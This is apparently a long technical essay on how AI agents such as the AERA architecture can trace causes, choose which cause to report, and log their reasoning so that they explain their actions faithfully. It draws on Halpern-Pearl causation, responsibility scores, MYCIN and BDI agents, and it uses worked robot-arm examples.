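If the agent can estimate the probabilities, it can rank candidate causes directly. Suppose it sends a grab command and the hand is empty afterwards. It assumes that exactly one of three hypotheses is true: the hand was out of line with the object, the gripper has a fault, or neither. The figures below are illustrative. The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before the agent sees the result of the grab.

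| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of an empty hand | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 58% |
| Gripper fault | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.020 | 13% |
| Neither | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.044 | 29% |

The products add up to 0.154. Dividing each product by this total, as Bayes' rule requires, gives the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis now that the agent has seen the empty hand. Misalignment is the most probable cause, though there is still a 42% chance that it is wrong.

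A model's reliability measures how often the effect follows the cause, so it gives the chance of an empty hand given a gripper fault. An agent that ranked causes by reliability alone would put the gripper fault first, even though faults are rare, because a faulty gripper always leaves the hand empty. To trace causes well, the agent therefore has to store how often each cause occurs, as well as each model's reliability. It can count misaligned grabs in its log, but it may have seen very few gripper faults, so its prior for them will be uncertain.

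Ranking hypotheses by total cost gives the same order as ranking them by probability if each cost is the negative logarithm of a probability, because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities. With natural logarithms, misalignment has a cost of 2.30 for the prior and 0.11 for the chance of an empty hand, or 2.41 in total. The total is 3.91 for the fault and 3.12 for "neither", so misalignment has the lowest cost and is also the most probable hypothesis.

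The "neither" row covers slips, sensor errors and causes the agent has never thought of. Without it, the posterior for misalignment would be 0.090/0.110, or about 82%, although the agent would have learned nothing new about the hand. Leake points out that a ranking only compares the candidates someone has come up with, so the best of them may still be a poor one. The table also assumes that only one hypothesis is true, so the agent would need another row for a hand that is both out of line and fitted with a faulty gripper.

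Now suppose that the agent checks a sensor in the fingers, which shows that they did not close. Let the chance of this reading be 0.90 if the gripper has a fault and 0.02 under each of the other two hypotheses, whether or not the hand is empty. The agent multiplies the earlier products by these chances:

- misalignment: 0.090 × 0.02 = 0.0018, or 9% of the new total;
- gripper fault: 0.020 × 0.90 = 0.0180, or 87%;
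- neither: 0.044 × 0.02 = 0.0009, or 4%.

The reading moves the gripper fault from last place to first because it is common with a fault and rare otherwise, whereas the empty hand was almost equally likely with a fault and with misalignment. When an agent has several candidates left at the end of a trace, it can look for an observation that is common with one candidate and rare with the others before it answers.

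### Leake's objection

Both methods try to find the explanation that is most likely to be true. Leake argues that the best explanation also depends on what someone wants it for. He gives four explanations for why a man called John broke into a cash machine. John needed money to repay a loan shark. He believed that robbing cash machines succeeds more often than robbing banks. His accomplice Mark, who was supposed to do it, was ill. The bank's security camera was away for repair. All four may be true at once, so we can't choose the best one by comparing their probabilities. A childhood friend who is shocked that John turned to crime wants to know about the debt. A bank officer trying to prevent the next robbery wants to know about the camera, and someone who expected Mark to do it wants to know that he was ill.

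Asking a narrower question solves only part of the problem. Suppose someone asks why nobody saw John. "The lights were broken" is a good answer if the asker thought the machine was well lit, but useless if they knew the place was dark and expected the guard to have night-vision goggles. Backward chaining from "nobody saw John" can find the broken lights in either case, because the starting fact doesn't include what the asker believed.

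Leake's alternative is to adapt stored explanations of similar surprises. To explain the racehorse Swale's unexpected death, a program retrieved the case of the singer Janis Joplin, who died from a drug overdose. It dropped the parts that did not fit a horse and suggested an accidental overdose of performance-enhancing drugs. This approach shortens the search and can direct it towards the kind of answer someone needs. However, the program rates plausibility mainly by resemblance to earlier cases, with only coarse estimates of likelihood, so a vivid earlier case could easily lead it to a rare cause. The example also doesn't test whether the suggestion about Swale was true.

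The objection doesn't affect the calculation for the robot arm, which shows only that a gripper fault was probably present when the grab failed. Suppose the agent also finds that a worn cable caused the fault and that a technician had skipped the inspection that would have revealed the wear. Even if the agent were practically certain of the fault, the worn cable and the skipped inspection, it would still have to decide which of them to mention.

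## Choosing the most important cause

A backward trace may end with several causes that all operated. Rörbeck writes that AERA can trace a fact back to its potential causes and "eventually select the most important one". The chapter's summary repeats this sentence but says "most promising" instead of "most important", which need not be the same cause. Rörbeck also uses "promising" for the simulated plan that AERA picks in each time frame, where it presumably means likely to reach the goal. A cause that has already operated can't be promising in that sense, and the thesis gives no rule for ranking past causes by either importance or promise.

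It does contain a general criterion for good explanations, which is that they should tell listeners about causes they do not know. Suppose a cat comes home wet. A listener who knows that it is raining should be told that the cat went outside, and one who knows only that the cat went outside should be told about the rain. To apply this criterion, AERA would need a model of what the listener knows, and Rörbeck does not describe one. The criterion also would not decide between the two causes if the listener knew neither.

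Later papers on AERA do not fill the gap. The closest is a formula for the value of an explanation, which Thórisson, Rörbeck and colleagues (2023) propose in *Explicit Goal-Driven Autonomous Self-Explanation Generation*:

value = R × V.

R (role fulfilment) is how well the explanation serves its purpose, such as revealing a hidden causal chain or a mistaken background assumption. V (validity) is how well the explanation picks out the relevant patterns, chains or assumptions. Both range from 0 to 1. An agent could in principle score every candidate cause and report the highest-scoring one. But Thórisson and colleagues give no way to measure R or V, and the definition of V depends on knowing what is relevant.

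Eberding and colleagues propose a way for AERA to weigh arguments for and against a plan to reach a future goal. AERA already chooses between action sequences using its confidence in what it knows. The arguments would also show what could block a plan and how to prevent that. The explanation includes every argument needed to defend the plan, so it doesn't single one out. It is also the same for every listener, whereas Thórisson and colleagues had suggested taking the listener's knowledge into account. OpenAERA's own list of papers, *Publications*, has nothing on explanation later than 2023, but it is incomplete and omits the paper by Eberding and colleagues.

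Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists have worked on the same problem for much longer, and an agent could borrow their rules.

### The but-for test

The simplest rule counts something as a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and Bertossi calls such a cause a counterfactual cause. An agent with structural equations can apply the test by computing what would have happened without the candidate cause. For example, a release command counts as a cause of the hand being empty if the hand would otherwise have stayed full.

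The test requires only one change at a time, and whatever passes it is something whose removal would have prevented the effect. It breaks down when two causes are each sufficient. Suppose an arm has two safety sensors, and either can stop it:

stop = 1 if sensor A or sensor B trips.

Suppose two people approach from opposite sides and trip sensors A and B at the same time. Either signal alone would have stopped the arm, so neither passes the test, and the arm seems to have stopped for no reason. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If one person had tripped both sensors, that person would at least pass the test, as a cause one step further back.

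In other cases the test counts too many events as causes. For example, the arm would not have stopped if nobody had switched it on that morning, or if the factory had never built it.

### Actual causes

Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, keep the idea that a cause makes a difference, but they let it make that difference under changed circumstances. In plain terms, a candidate is an actual cause of an effect if it meets four conditions:

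1. The candidate and the effect both happened.
2. There is a way of setting other variables in the model so that removing the candidate also removes the effect.
3. If the candidate keeps its actual value, the effect still occurs under those settings, and it also occurs if only some of the other variables change.
4. The candidate contains nothing superfluous. This matters when it consists of several events.

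To test whether sensor A caused the stop, we suppose that B did not trip. The arm then keeps running if we remove the signal from A, and stops if we restore it. A is therefore an actual cause of the stop, and B is too, by the same reasoning.

The third condition excludes factors that matter only in an invented situation. Suppose that only A trips and the arm stops, while a third sensor, C, is switched on but has nobody in front of it. Switching on C meets the second condition, because if A had not tripped and someone had stood at C, the arm would have stopped only with C switched on. But it fails the third condition and is not a cause, because if we change A alone and leave the space at C empty, the arm keeps running even though C is on.

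The definition also handles backups. Suppose B now trips only if A doesn't. A person walks up, A trips, and the arm stops. By the but-for test, A is not a cause, because B would have stopped the arm anyway. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, we can keep B untripped, as it actually was, and remove the signal from A. The arm then keeps running, so A is the cause.

Researchers still disagree about overdetermination. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows other variables to be held fixed only at their actual values. Under this definition, the signals from the two sensors that tripped together are jointly the cause, and each signal is only part of it.

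The answer also depends on which variables the modeller allows as possible causes before any test begins. Halpern and Pearl distinguish endogenous variables, which the model's equations determine, from exogenous variables, which the model takes as given. Only endogenous variables can be causes. Bertossi describes them as the variables we have some control over, and notes that the choice depends on the application. In his circuit example, the inputs are exogenous and faults in the gates are endogenous, so no input can count as a cause of the wrong output.

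### Degrees of responsibility

Actual causation is a yes-or-no matter. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned it into a score:

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the candidate makes the difference. Something that is not an actual cause scores 0. For the two sensors, we have to change one signal before the other becomes decisive, so k = 1 and each scores 1/2. With three sensors that all tripped, each would score 1/3.

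Suppose 11 people all vote for a proposal. For one vote to be decisive, five of the others must switch sides, which makes the count 6–5. So k = 5 and each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. If the actual count is 6–5, each voter in the majority is already decisive and has a responsibility of 1.

These scores are not shares of a total, since they add up to 6 for the narrow vote and 11/6 for the unanimous one. An agent would therefore be wrong to report a responsibility of 1/2 as "this sensor was 50% of the cause", even though the two scores of 1/2 happen to add up to 1.

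Scores can also differ within one event. Bertossi applies the measure to a database that lists items and the links between them. A query returns yes if any link starts and ends at listed items, which may be the same item. Suppose b and c are on the list, with one link from c to b and another from b to itself. Deleting b from the list changes the answer from yes to no, so b scores 1. Deleting c changes the answer only if the link from b to itself is also deleted, so c scores 1/2. Here the score gives an agent a reason to mention b first.

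Chockler and Halpern define an agent's blame as the responsibility it could expect to have, given what it knew before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but nobody knows who. The marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. We need responsibility to explain why the prisoner died, and blame to judge the marksmen's decision to fire.

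Responsibility works well when causes can substitute for one another, but it doesn't rank causes that are all needed for the effect. A forest fire needs both the lit match and the oxygen, so each scores 1. The score also counts an ordinary change, such as a sensor failing to trip, the same as a far-fetched one, such as the air losing its oxygen. Finding the smallest k can also be slow, since 20 other variables have over a million subsets.

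The score would also be hard to compute in AERA because its models don't specify how several causes of one effect combine, and the score depends on that. For example, each sensor scores 1/2 if either signal is enough, but 1 if the arm needs both.

### Abnormal causes

Miller (2018) surveyed over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. He concludes that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and instead pick one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number, guided by certain biases. He also warns that designers of AI systems mostly rely on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although experts on a system are poorly placed to judge what helps a lay user. This is a reason to look at experiments before deciding what "most important" should mean.

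The best-known pattern is that people name whatever is abnormal. They blame a forest fire on a lit match rather than on oxygen, because oxygen is always in the air and lit matches are rare in forests. In a workshop that keeps out oxygen and is full of sparks all day, they would blame a fire on a leak that let oxygen in, even though the physics of the fire is the same.

Hilton and Slugoski (1986), in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, built a theory on this pattern. Psychologists had long known that people's causal judgments depend on three kinds of background information. Suppose Ralph trips over Joan's feet while dancing. People attribute this to Ralph if hardly anyone else trips over her feet, to Joan if he trips over hardly anyone else's, and to the circumstances that evening if the two usually dance without trouble. Hilton and Slugoski proposed that each kind of information affects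 these judgments by showing which factor is abnormal. When participants read short descriptions of events with different combinations of this information, their causal judgments largely followed the theory. General knowledge also mattered. For example, being told that nearly everyone buys something at a supermarket adds little to what people already know.

"Abnormal" can mean unusual or against the rules. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and Actual Causal Strength*, found that both the rules and the structure of the situation affect causal judgments. In one of their stories, Billy and Suzy enter a room at the same time and a motion detector goes off. In some versions their boss had told both of them to come, and in others the boss had told one of them to stay away. The detector needed two people to set it off in some versions and only one in others. Participants rated how far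 they agreed that a given person had caused it to go off. Breaking the boss's rule raised a person's rating when the detector needed two people and lowered it when one was enough.

Icard and colleagues had predicted this reversal with a formula. Let p be how normal the candidate is, which for events without rules can simply be how often it occurs. Then

strength = (1 − p) × N + p × S.

N is 1 if the effect disappears when we remove only the candidate, and 0 if it does not. S is the chance of the effect when the candidate is present and the other factors vary as they usually do. For example, a grab might fail only if the gripper is weak, which happens 10% of the time, and the object is smooth, which happens 90% of the time. The strength of the weak gripper is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The strength of the smooth object is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the rarer factor scores much higher.

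Suppose two sensors can each stop the arm. Sensor A trips on 90% of runs and sensor B on 10%, and both have just tripped. If only one signal were removed, the arm would still stop, so N = 0 for each. Either signal is enough to stop the arm by itself, so S = 1. The strength then equals p, which is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. An agent that always names the rarest cause would match people's judgments about the gripper, but here it would wrongly name B.

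Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, propose instead that people imagine alternatives that are likely in general and close to what happened, then judge a factor by how strongly it correlates with the effect across those alternatives. They reanalysed earlier data and ran new experiments. The earlier data included games of chance in which a player draws coloured balls from boxes with known proportions, which let researchers vary the probabilities in small steps. Quillien and Lucas report that their theory fitted people's judgments better than its rivals. For the failed grab, this theory and the previous one both rank the weak gripper above the smooth object. In a simplified version of Quillien and Lucas's theory that samples alternatives by frequency alone, the correlation with failure is 0.94 for the weak gripper and 0.10 for the smooth object.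 Researchers need finer measurements than a ranking to tell the two theories apart.

These experiments are good evidence about what people call "the cause" in short written stories, but they don't show that this answer helps the listener. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, argue that it does, because abnormal factors are usually sensible things to change. It makes more sense to ban matches in a forest than to remove the air. The listener is also more likely to know about common factors already, so choosing the abnormal one often agrees with Rörbeck's criterion. But an agent that copied people's judgments would also copy their tendency to single out whoever broke a rule, even where changing the equipment would prevent more failures.

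AERA has some of the data it would need for such a rule, since it can count how often a recorded fact held in the past. But its models already single out one factor. A trace gives the grab command as the cause and the state of the object as context, even though a command the agent has issued a thousand times is the least abnormal part of a failed grab.

### Causes that someone can control

R. G. Collingwood's *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940) describes a car that skids on a bend and overturns. The driver says the cause was cornering too fast, the county surveyor says it was a fault in the road surface, and the manufacturer says it was a fault in the car's design. Each names the factor that they can change. The example suggests that an agent that helps people prevent failures should report the cause that the listener can do something about.

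Control also affects how people imagine alternatives. *Event Controllability in Counterfactual Thinking* (Girotto, Legrenzi and Rizzo, 1991) uses a story about a man who gets home too late to save his wife after several delays. One delay was his own decision to stop at a bar, while others were outside his control. When participants said how things could have gone differently, they mostly changed his decision. The event people imagine changing is related to the one they would call the cause, but the two aren't always the same.

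An agent can apply this rule to itself quite easily, because it knows which commands it can issue. For other listeners, it needs to know what they can change and how much effort or loss each change would involve. Otherwise the rule gives silly answers, such as blaming a failure on the operator's decision to switch on the arm, because leaving it off would always have prevented the failure.

### The contrast in the question

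Miller finds that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, which he calls the foil. They often leave the foil unstated, so "Why did the arm stop?" may mean "Why did it stop instead of slowing down?" or "Why did this arm stop and not the one next to it?"

A foil narrows the search. Rörbeck cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that it is easier to explain the difference between two things than to explain one of them completely, and adds that contrast makes an explanation easier to compute. An agent could proceed as follows:

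1. Trace the event that happened.
2. Trace the foil, or simulate how it would have come about.
3. Discard the causes that both have in common.
4. Report a remaining cause that accounts for the difference.

If two arms had the same power supply and program, but only one had a person nearby, the power supply and program can't explain why the arms behaved differently. The agent therefore answers that someone tripped the sensor. It doesn't need to decide whether the power supply is important in general.

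The method requires a foil that the agent can trace or simulate. An agent with no model of how an arm slows down cannot explain why the arm stopped instead of slowing down. Many differences may also remain after the comparison, such as the arms' age, colour and position, so the agent still has to test which of them would have changed the outcome.

### One dropped sphere, several answers

Consider an invented failure in which an arm drops a glass sphere while carrying it. The agent has found out exactly what happened. A cable in the gripper had worn, and a technician had skipped the inspection at which she would have replaced it. The agent had ordered a fast move. There was oil on the sphere and moisture on the fingers, and either would have made the contact slippery. The equations are:

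- weak grip = worn cable and skipped inspection;
- slippery contact = oil or moisture;
- drop = weak grip and fast move and slippery contact.

The table applies the rules that give a definite result. The frequencies are illustrative and independent of one another. The last column uses the formula from Icard and colleagues, with frequency as the measure of normality.

| Factor | How often present | Passes the but-for test | Responsibility | Strength |
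|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn cable | 2% | yes | 1 | 0.98 |
| Skipped inspection | 60% | yes | 1 | 0.40 |
| Fast move | 90% | yes | 1 | 0.10 |
| Oil | 5% | no | 1/2 | below 0.01 |
| Moisture | 30% | no | 1/2 | below 0.01 |

The but-for test and the responsibility score both rank three causes equally. Using frequency to choose among them favours the worn cable. If "abnormal" means against the rules, the skipped inspection is the most important cause, because the company requires inspections even though technicians skip most of them.

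Which cause is most important depends on what each person or agent can control. The agent has to carry another sphere in a minute and can only slow down until someone repairs the gripper, so it should store the fast move as the cause for its own planning. The maintenance manager can't choose the speed of each move but can enforce inspections.

The contrast in the question can reverse the ranking. Suppose someone asks why the arm dropped the sphere today when it carried the same sphere safely yesterday. Yesterday the cable was just as worn, nobody had inspected it, and the move was just as fast, but the sphere and the fingers were dry. The right answer is the slippery contact, caused by both the oil and the moisture, even though these rank last in every column except frequency. If the person instead compares this arm with another that had also missed its inspection but carried an equally slippery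 sphere at the same speed, the answer is the worn cable again.

Every factor in the table already has a posterior probability of 1, so more evidence about the failure would not settle the choice. Miller says more generally that the most likely explanation is not always the best one for a person, and Leake's cash-machine robbery is another example.

"Most important" may well have a default meaning, since participants in the experiments picked out a cause without anyone telling them the purpose. For the dropped sphere, the default would probably be the worn cable, which is a reasonable first answer when the agent knows nothing about the asker. But it is a guess about what the asker wants, and it would be wrong for the person comparing today with yesterday. An agent that has a choice of causes can do better by first asking "compared with what?" or "what do you want to change?"

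In the formula from Thórisson and colleagues, R measures how well an explanation serves its purpose. "The move was too fast" would get a high R for planning the next move and a low one for scheduling inspections. The agent therefore needs the reply, which tells it the purpose, before it can calculate R and rank the causes by it.

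## Reporting why the agent made a prediction or took an action

The causes of the dropped sphere were events in the world, which an agent could trace with its models and a log of what had happened. To explain its own predictions and commands, the agent needs another kind of log, an inference record that stores its reasoning steps. Without this record, it could use its models to identify the reasons it might have had, but not the one it used.

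### A prediction and a command

In Rörbeck's arm example, the agent issues a release command while the hand is holding the cube. The command matches the left-hand side of M4, the model for releasing. AERA fills in the model's variables with this hand and these times, and predicts that the hand will hold nothing. When a person asks the visualiser where this prediction came from, it gives a one-step explanation that consists of the release command and M4.

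The agent could not reliably work out this answer from its models alone. If it also had a model in which smooth objects slip out of the grip, and the cube was smooth, backward chaining from the empty hand would lead to both that model and M4. Only the record would show that M4 had produced the prediction. The answer also holds if the prediction fails. If the cube sticks to the fingers, the agent can still explain why it expected an empty hand.

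The record of a command leads back to a goal. In every time frame, AERA chains backward from its goal to commands that might achieve it and simulates several branches. At the end of the frame it commits to the most promising branch. Rörbeck gives three steps from one such branch:

1. goal: the sphere is at position 15;
2. subgoal: the hand is at position 0;
3. command: move the hand by −25.

The third step follows from the backward guard for moving, since the hand was at 25. The step from the goal to the subgoal is less obvious, but AERA seems to have derived it from M2 and M3. To bring the sphere to 15, the hand must first grab it at its current position, presumably 0.

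The agent explains the move by reading these steps in reverse, from the command up to the goal. It can stop after one step and answer that it wanted the hand at 0, or continue to the sphere.

### What the agent has to log

A record that supports such answers needs at least five kinds of entry. The second plan in the table is hypothetical.

| Entry | Example from the arm | What the agent cannot do without it |
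|---|---|---|
| Inputs | hand at 25 and sphere at 0, with times | separate what it believed then from what it has learned since |
| Models and their versions | M4 with its reliability at the time | explain an old decision after revising the model |
| Bindings | which hand and which object filled the variables | tell which of two hands the prediction was about |
| Rejected branches | a second plan and its score | explain why it did not do something else |
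| Point of commitment | the branch it chose and the time frame | tell the plan it acted on from plans it only simulated |

The inputs have to be the agent's beliefs, including false ones. If the camera wrongly placed the sphere at 0, that reading explains the move. The log also has to show when the agent committed to an action, because AERA's simulations contain commands that it never sends. If these were mixed with real decisions, the agent would report reasons for things it never did.

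Saving the agent's full state at every step would slow it down. In *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues use a faster method from earlier work on debugging. The program stores only key changes, such as a new belief or goal, and uses them to reconstruct the state at any earlier step.

### The reason used and a reason that would have justified the act

An agent without a record could still answer questions about its actions. It could chain backward from its goals to find a plan that contains the action, then report that plan. This gives a reason that would justify the action, but the agent may have acted for a different reason.

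Suppose the arm's position sensor drifts, and the agent can reset it by moving the hand against a stop at position 0. The hand is empty at 25 and the sphere is at 0. The agent has two goals and finds a plan for each:

- to deliver the sphere: move by −25, grab, move by 15, release;
- to reset the sensor: move by −25.

If every step works 90% of the time, the delivery plan scores 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and the reset plan scores 0.9. The agent commits to the reset plan and moves the hand. The sensor resets, and someone asks why the hand moved by −25.

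The agent moved the hand as part of its plan to reset the sensor, and its record links the command to that plan. If it now chains backward from its current goals instead, it finds only the delivery, because the sensor is already reset but the sphere still has to get to 15. It then answers that it moved the hand to fetch the sphere. Each step in this answer is valid, and the delivery plan would have been a good reason to move, but it isn't the plan the agent acted on.

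The two answers lead to different predictions. If the sphere had been at 10, fetching it would have taken a move of −15, while resetting the sensor would still have taken a move of −25. Someone who believed the first answer would therefore predict the wrong move. An experimenter could use this difference to test which answer is faithful.

The rejected plan is also worth reporting. Without the drifting sensor, the agent would have committed to the delivery plan and made the same move. Resetting the sensor was therefore the agent's reason for the move, but it fails the but-for test as a cause. The best answer is that the agent moved to reset the sensor and would have made the same move anyway to fetch the sphere. It can give this answer only if it logged the rejected plan.

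A justification made after the fact is still useful for deciding whether a move was sensible or whether to let the arm repeat it. It misleads people only when the agent presents it as the reason it acted. Rörbeck does not clearly separate making a new justification from looking up the recorded reasoning. He writes that AERA can explain "taken actions by backward chaining", but in his example the agent retraces the inference steps it took before issuing the command. The two methods are easy to confuse because AERA also plans by backward chaining, so the record itself contains a backward chain. To report its reason, the agent has to look up that chain instead of running a new one.

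### What a complete record leaves out

A record of a decision shows that M4 produced the prediction, but not why the agent had learned M4, because the record starts from the models the agent already had. Rörbeck raises this problem with SOAR, another of the architectures he compared, which chooses actions using rules and learned preferences. He expects it would be easy to link SOAR's actions to its rules but hard to trace where the rules and preferences came from, because learning from rewards leaves little for an explanation to use.

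AERA is in a better position because a specific event triggers each new model. The agent could log that event and the model's later successes and failures, but it would have to keep this learning history in addition to its record of decisions.

The record also has no entries for branches that the agent never explored. Suppose the sphere could have rolled to position 15 along a rail, and someone asks why the agent did not use the rail. The agent may have had no model of rails, or it may have run out of time before it got to that model, and the record would look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the agent would need a log of the search, including the order in which it took up subgoals and which ones were still pending when the time frame ended.

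### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

Researchers encountered both gaps with MYCIN, a 1970s program that helped doctors identify the bacteria causing an infection and choose drugs. Its explanations developed from a debugging tool. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts that Edward Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's developers, had added a command that displayed the rule the program was considering. The team saw that displaying the same rule in plain English would partly justify to a doctor the questions MYCIN asked.

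MYCIN chains backward from goals such as identifying an organism, and it can ask the doctor for facts it lacks. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe MYCIN's record of its inferences, which they call the history tree. For each goal, the tree lists the questions MYCIN asked and the rules it tried, and shows why any rule failed. In one example, Rule 009 failed on its first condition and Rule 003 succeeded.

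When MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, the doctor can type WHY. MYCIN answers that the information will help determine the organism's category. It lists what it has already established about the organism, including its shape and its response to a standard staining test, and gives the rule it is trying to apply: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. If the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN moves up one level and answers that it needs the category to identify the organism.

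HOW goes in the other direction, from a conclusion to its support. When the doctor asks how MYCIN got the result of the staining test, it replies that the doctor gave it in answer to question 11. For the arm, WHY would lead from the move to the subgoal and then to the sphere. HOW would lead from the belief that the sphere is at 0 to the camera's reading.

MYCIN can also explain why it did not use a rule. In an example from Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, a user asks whether MYCIN considered that the patient might be taking steroids. MYCIN answers that Rule 543 could have used this fact, but that MYCIN had already determined that the patient was not taking them. When the user asks how it determined this, MYCIN cites Rule 395.

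These answers are faithful only as long as the explaining part of the program matches the reasoning part. MYCIN cannot read the code that decides which rules to try, so the programmers built their knowledge of that code into the routines that answer questions. If someone changed the code without updating the routines, MYCIN could describe a procedure it no longer followed.

### The reasons behind the rules

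Clancey discovered how much MYCIN's explanations left out when he tried to use its rules to teach medical students through a tutoring program called GUIDON. One rule forbids prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN could report that it had avoided the drug because the patient was six. But it had no record that age matters because tetracycline settles in growing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. A doctor who knows this can judge when to break the rule, for instance if no other drug would save the child. Wallis and Shortliffe give a similar example, in which MYCIN's rule for prescribing two antibiotics together does not mention that each makes the other more effective.

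Some rules need little justification. For example, the rule that male patients are not pregnant is simply a fact about the world. Clancey considers rules about causes the hardest to justify because they depend on an underlying disease process.

He also found that MYCIN could not explain its strategy. Rule 543 leads it to establish that the infection is meningitis before asking whether bacteria caused it, because the rule's author wrote the conditions in that order. The author had a reason, but MYCIN does not store it. In other cases the order has no medical reason. For example, MYCIN may ask about alcoholism before steroids because someone entered the rule about alcoholism first. A trace shows the order of the questions in both cases, but not whether anyone had a reason for it.

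The weights in MYCIN's causal rules are hard to interpret because, according to Clancey, they generally combine how probable a diagnosis is with how important it is to consider when choosing a treatment. A doctor who took a weight of 0.4 to mean a 40% chance could therefore be wrong, even if MYCIN had used exactly that number.

Swartout makes the same criticism more generally in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*. A trace can show what a program did, but usually not why that was reasonable, because programmers need to know the reasons only while writing the program and leave them out of the code.

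Both researchers built systems that stored some of the missing knowledge. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991) describes NEOMYCIN, in which Clancey's team wrote the strategy separately from the medical rules. If a doctor asks why it is asking about a recent hospital stay, NEOMYCIN can answer that it is completing its information about the patient by asking about medical history. Swartout's XPLAIN generates the consulting program from general principles and facts about the field, and records which of these it used for each part.

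XPLAIN's justifications are therefore records of how it arrived at a rule. An expert who justifies a rule after writing it may give a good argument that played no part in the rule's origin, so the difference between a recorded reason and a later justification applies to rules as well as to actions. Clancey found that doctors often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) later called justifications added after a rule is written "post-hoc design rationales", which help people interpret and improve the rule but do not prove it correct.

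AERA learns its rules from experience, so it could at least record the evidence for them. But as Southwick puts it, "shallow rules give shallow explanations," and M4 contains nothing about why a release command empties the hand. To explain that, the agent would need more detailed models, such as one in which the command opens the fingers and another in which an object falls once the fingers stop pressing on it.

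### Agents with beliefs, desires and intentions

Another family of agents decides what to do using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing, often together with its plans for reaching them. A programmer writes the plans in advance. Each plan has a trigger, such as a new goal, and a condition. The agent can use the plan only if the condition follows from what it believes and wants.

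Koeman and colleagues built a prototype that answers questions about such agents from a log of events. The log contains each new belief, goal and intention, the plans that were applicable at each point, the plan the agent selected, and the actions it took. To explain an action, the program does the following:

1. It finds the action in the log and notes which intention it belonged to.
2. It searches backward for the most recent point at which the agent selected a plan containing that action for the same intention.
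3. It reports the condition that made the plan applicable and the event that triggered it.
4. If the user wants to know more, it explains the beliefs and goals behind these in the same way, until it reaches an observation or something the agent started with.

An agent may switch between several plans, so the log entry just before an action may have nothing to do with that action. The program therefore has to keep track of intentions. Koeman and colleagues give each intention a number. In the example of the sensor and the sphere, these numbers would show that the move by −25 belonged to the intention to reset the sensor.

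Koeman and colleagues tried the program on an agent that guides an unmanned aircraft between the legs of an oil rig and chooses a route according to the wind and the acceptable risk. A dictionary turned the agent's internal terms into English. The agent's developers, who already knew how it worked, said informally that the explanations would be useful to the experts who operate such aircraft. Koeman and colleagues acknowledge that they had not formally evaluated the prototype.

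The prototype also cannot be used to explain why the agent did not do something. This matters because its agents, by default, select the first applicable plan the programmer listed. Suppose the wind is light enough for both a northern and a southern route. The agent takes the northern one and reports that the wind was light enough. The agent did check this, but it was equally true of the southern route. The agent chose the northern route because the programmer had listed it first. The log contains both applicable plans, so a better report could at least mention the alternative.

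### Arguments for and against a plan

A chain from a goal to a command also cannot explain everything an agent does to carry out a plan. In the example from Eberding and colleagues, the imagined agent is walking to a water hole to avoid getting thirsty. The chain from thirst to water to walking explains why the agent is on the path, but not why it throws a stone at a dark shape, since the stone brings it no closer to the water.

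Eberding and colleagues explain such actions using assumption-based argumentation, a formal method for working out which claims can be defended against objections. An argument consists of assumptions and rules that lead from them to a conclusion. An attack is an argument for the opposite of one of those assumptions. A plan is acceptable if the agent can answer every attack on it with a counterattack.

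The agent builds its plan as follows:

1. It chains backward from the goal to find actions that would achieve it.
2. For each model it uses, it looks for other models that imply the first one will not hold.
3. It chains backward from each such threat to find a way of preventing it.
4. It adds the countermeasure to the plan.

The plan to walk to the water hole assumes a clear path. The agent has seen a snake nearby, and after setting out it notices the dark shape, a possible attack on the plan. If someone asks why it is looking at the shape, it can answer that the shape may be the snake, which would keep it from the water. The agent then adds the throw to its plan to test whether the shape is the snake, and has to revise only the part of the plan that the new observation affects.

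When the agent reports its argument, the listener can see which assumption to challenge. Here the agent assumes that a snake would move when a stone lands beside it, but a snake might lie still.

The arguments belong in the inference record if the agent weighed them before it acted. If it constructed them later to answer a question, they are an after-the-fact justification, however thorough.

AERA could already represent some attacks, because its negative preconditions predict that a model will fail. But Eberding and colleagues write that, as of 2024, AERA did not handle conflicting goals or competing ways of reaching a goal, and that they were adding argumentation to handle them. This seems to contradict Rörbeck's account, in which AERA chooses among several simulated branches. Both accounts can be right if AERA compares the scores of branches but does not reason about how one plan interferes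 with another.

Thompson and Thórisson, in *ABA Argument Graphs with Constraints*, describe the part of this work that existed as running software. Existing argumentation software could only handle specific values, such as a particular hand moving by exactly 10. They added variables and constraints, so that a single rule covers any hand and any distance. In their example, the hand starts at 25 and the goal is to have it at 35, so the program works out that the hand must move by 10. If a constraint limited the move to less than 5, the program would abandon that branch. The visualiser can display the argument while the program is still building it. The example includes no attack on the plan, so it does not show AERA defending a plan against an objection.

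### What AERA's developers have demonstrated

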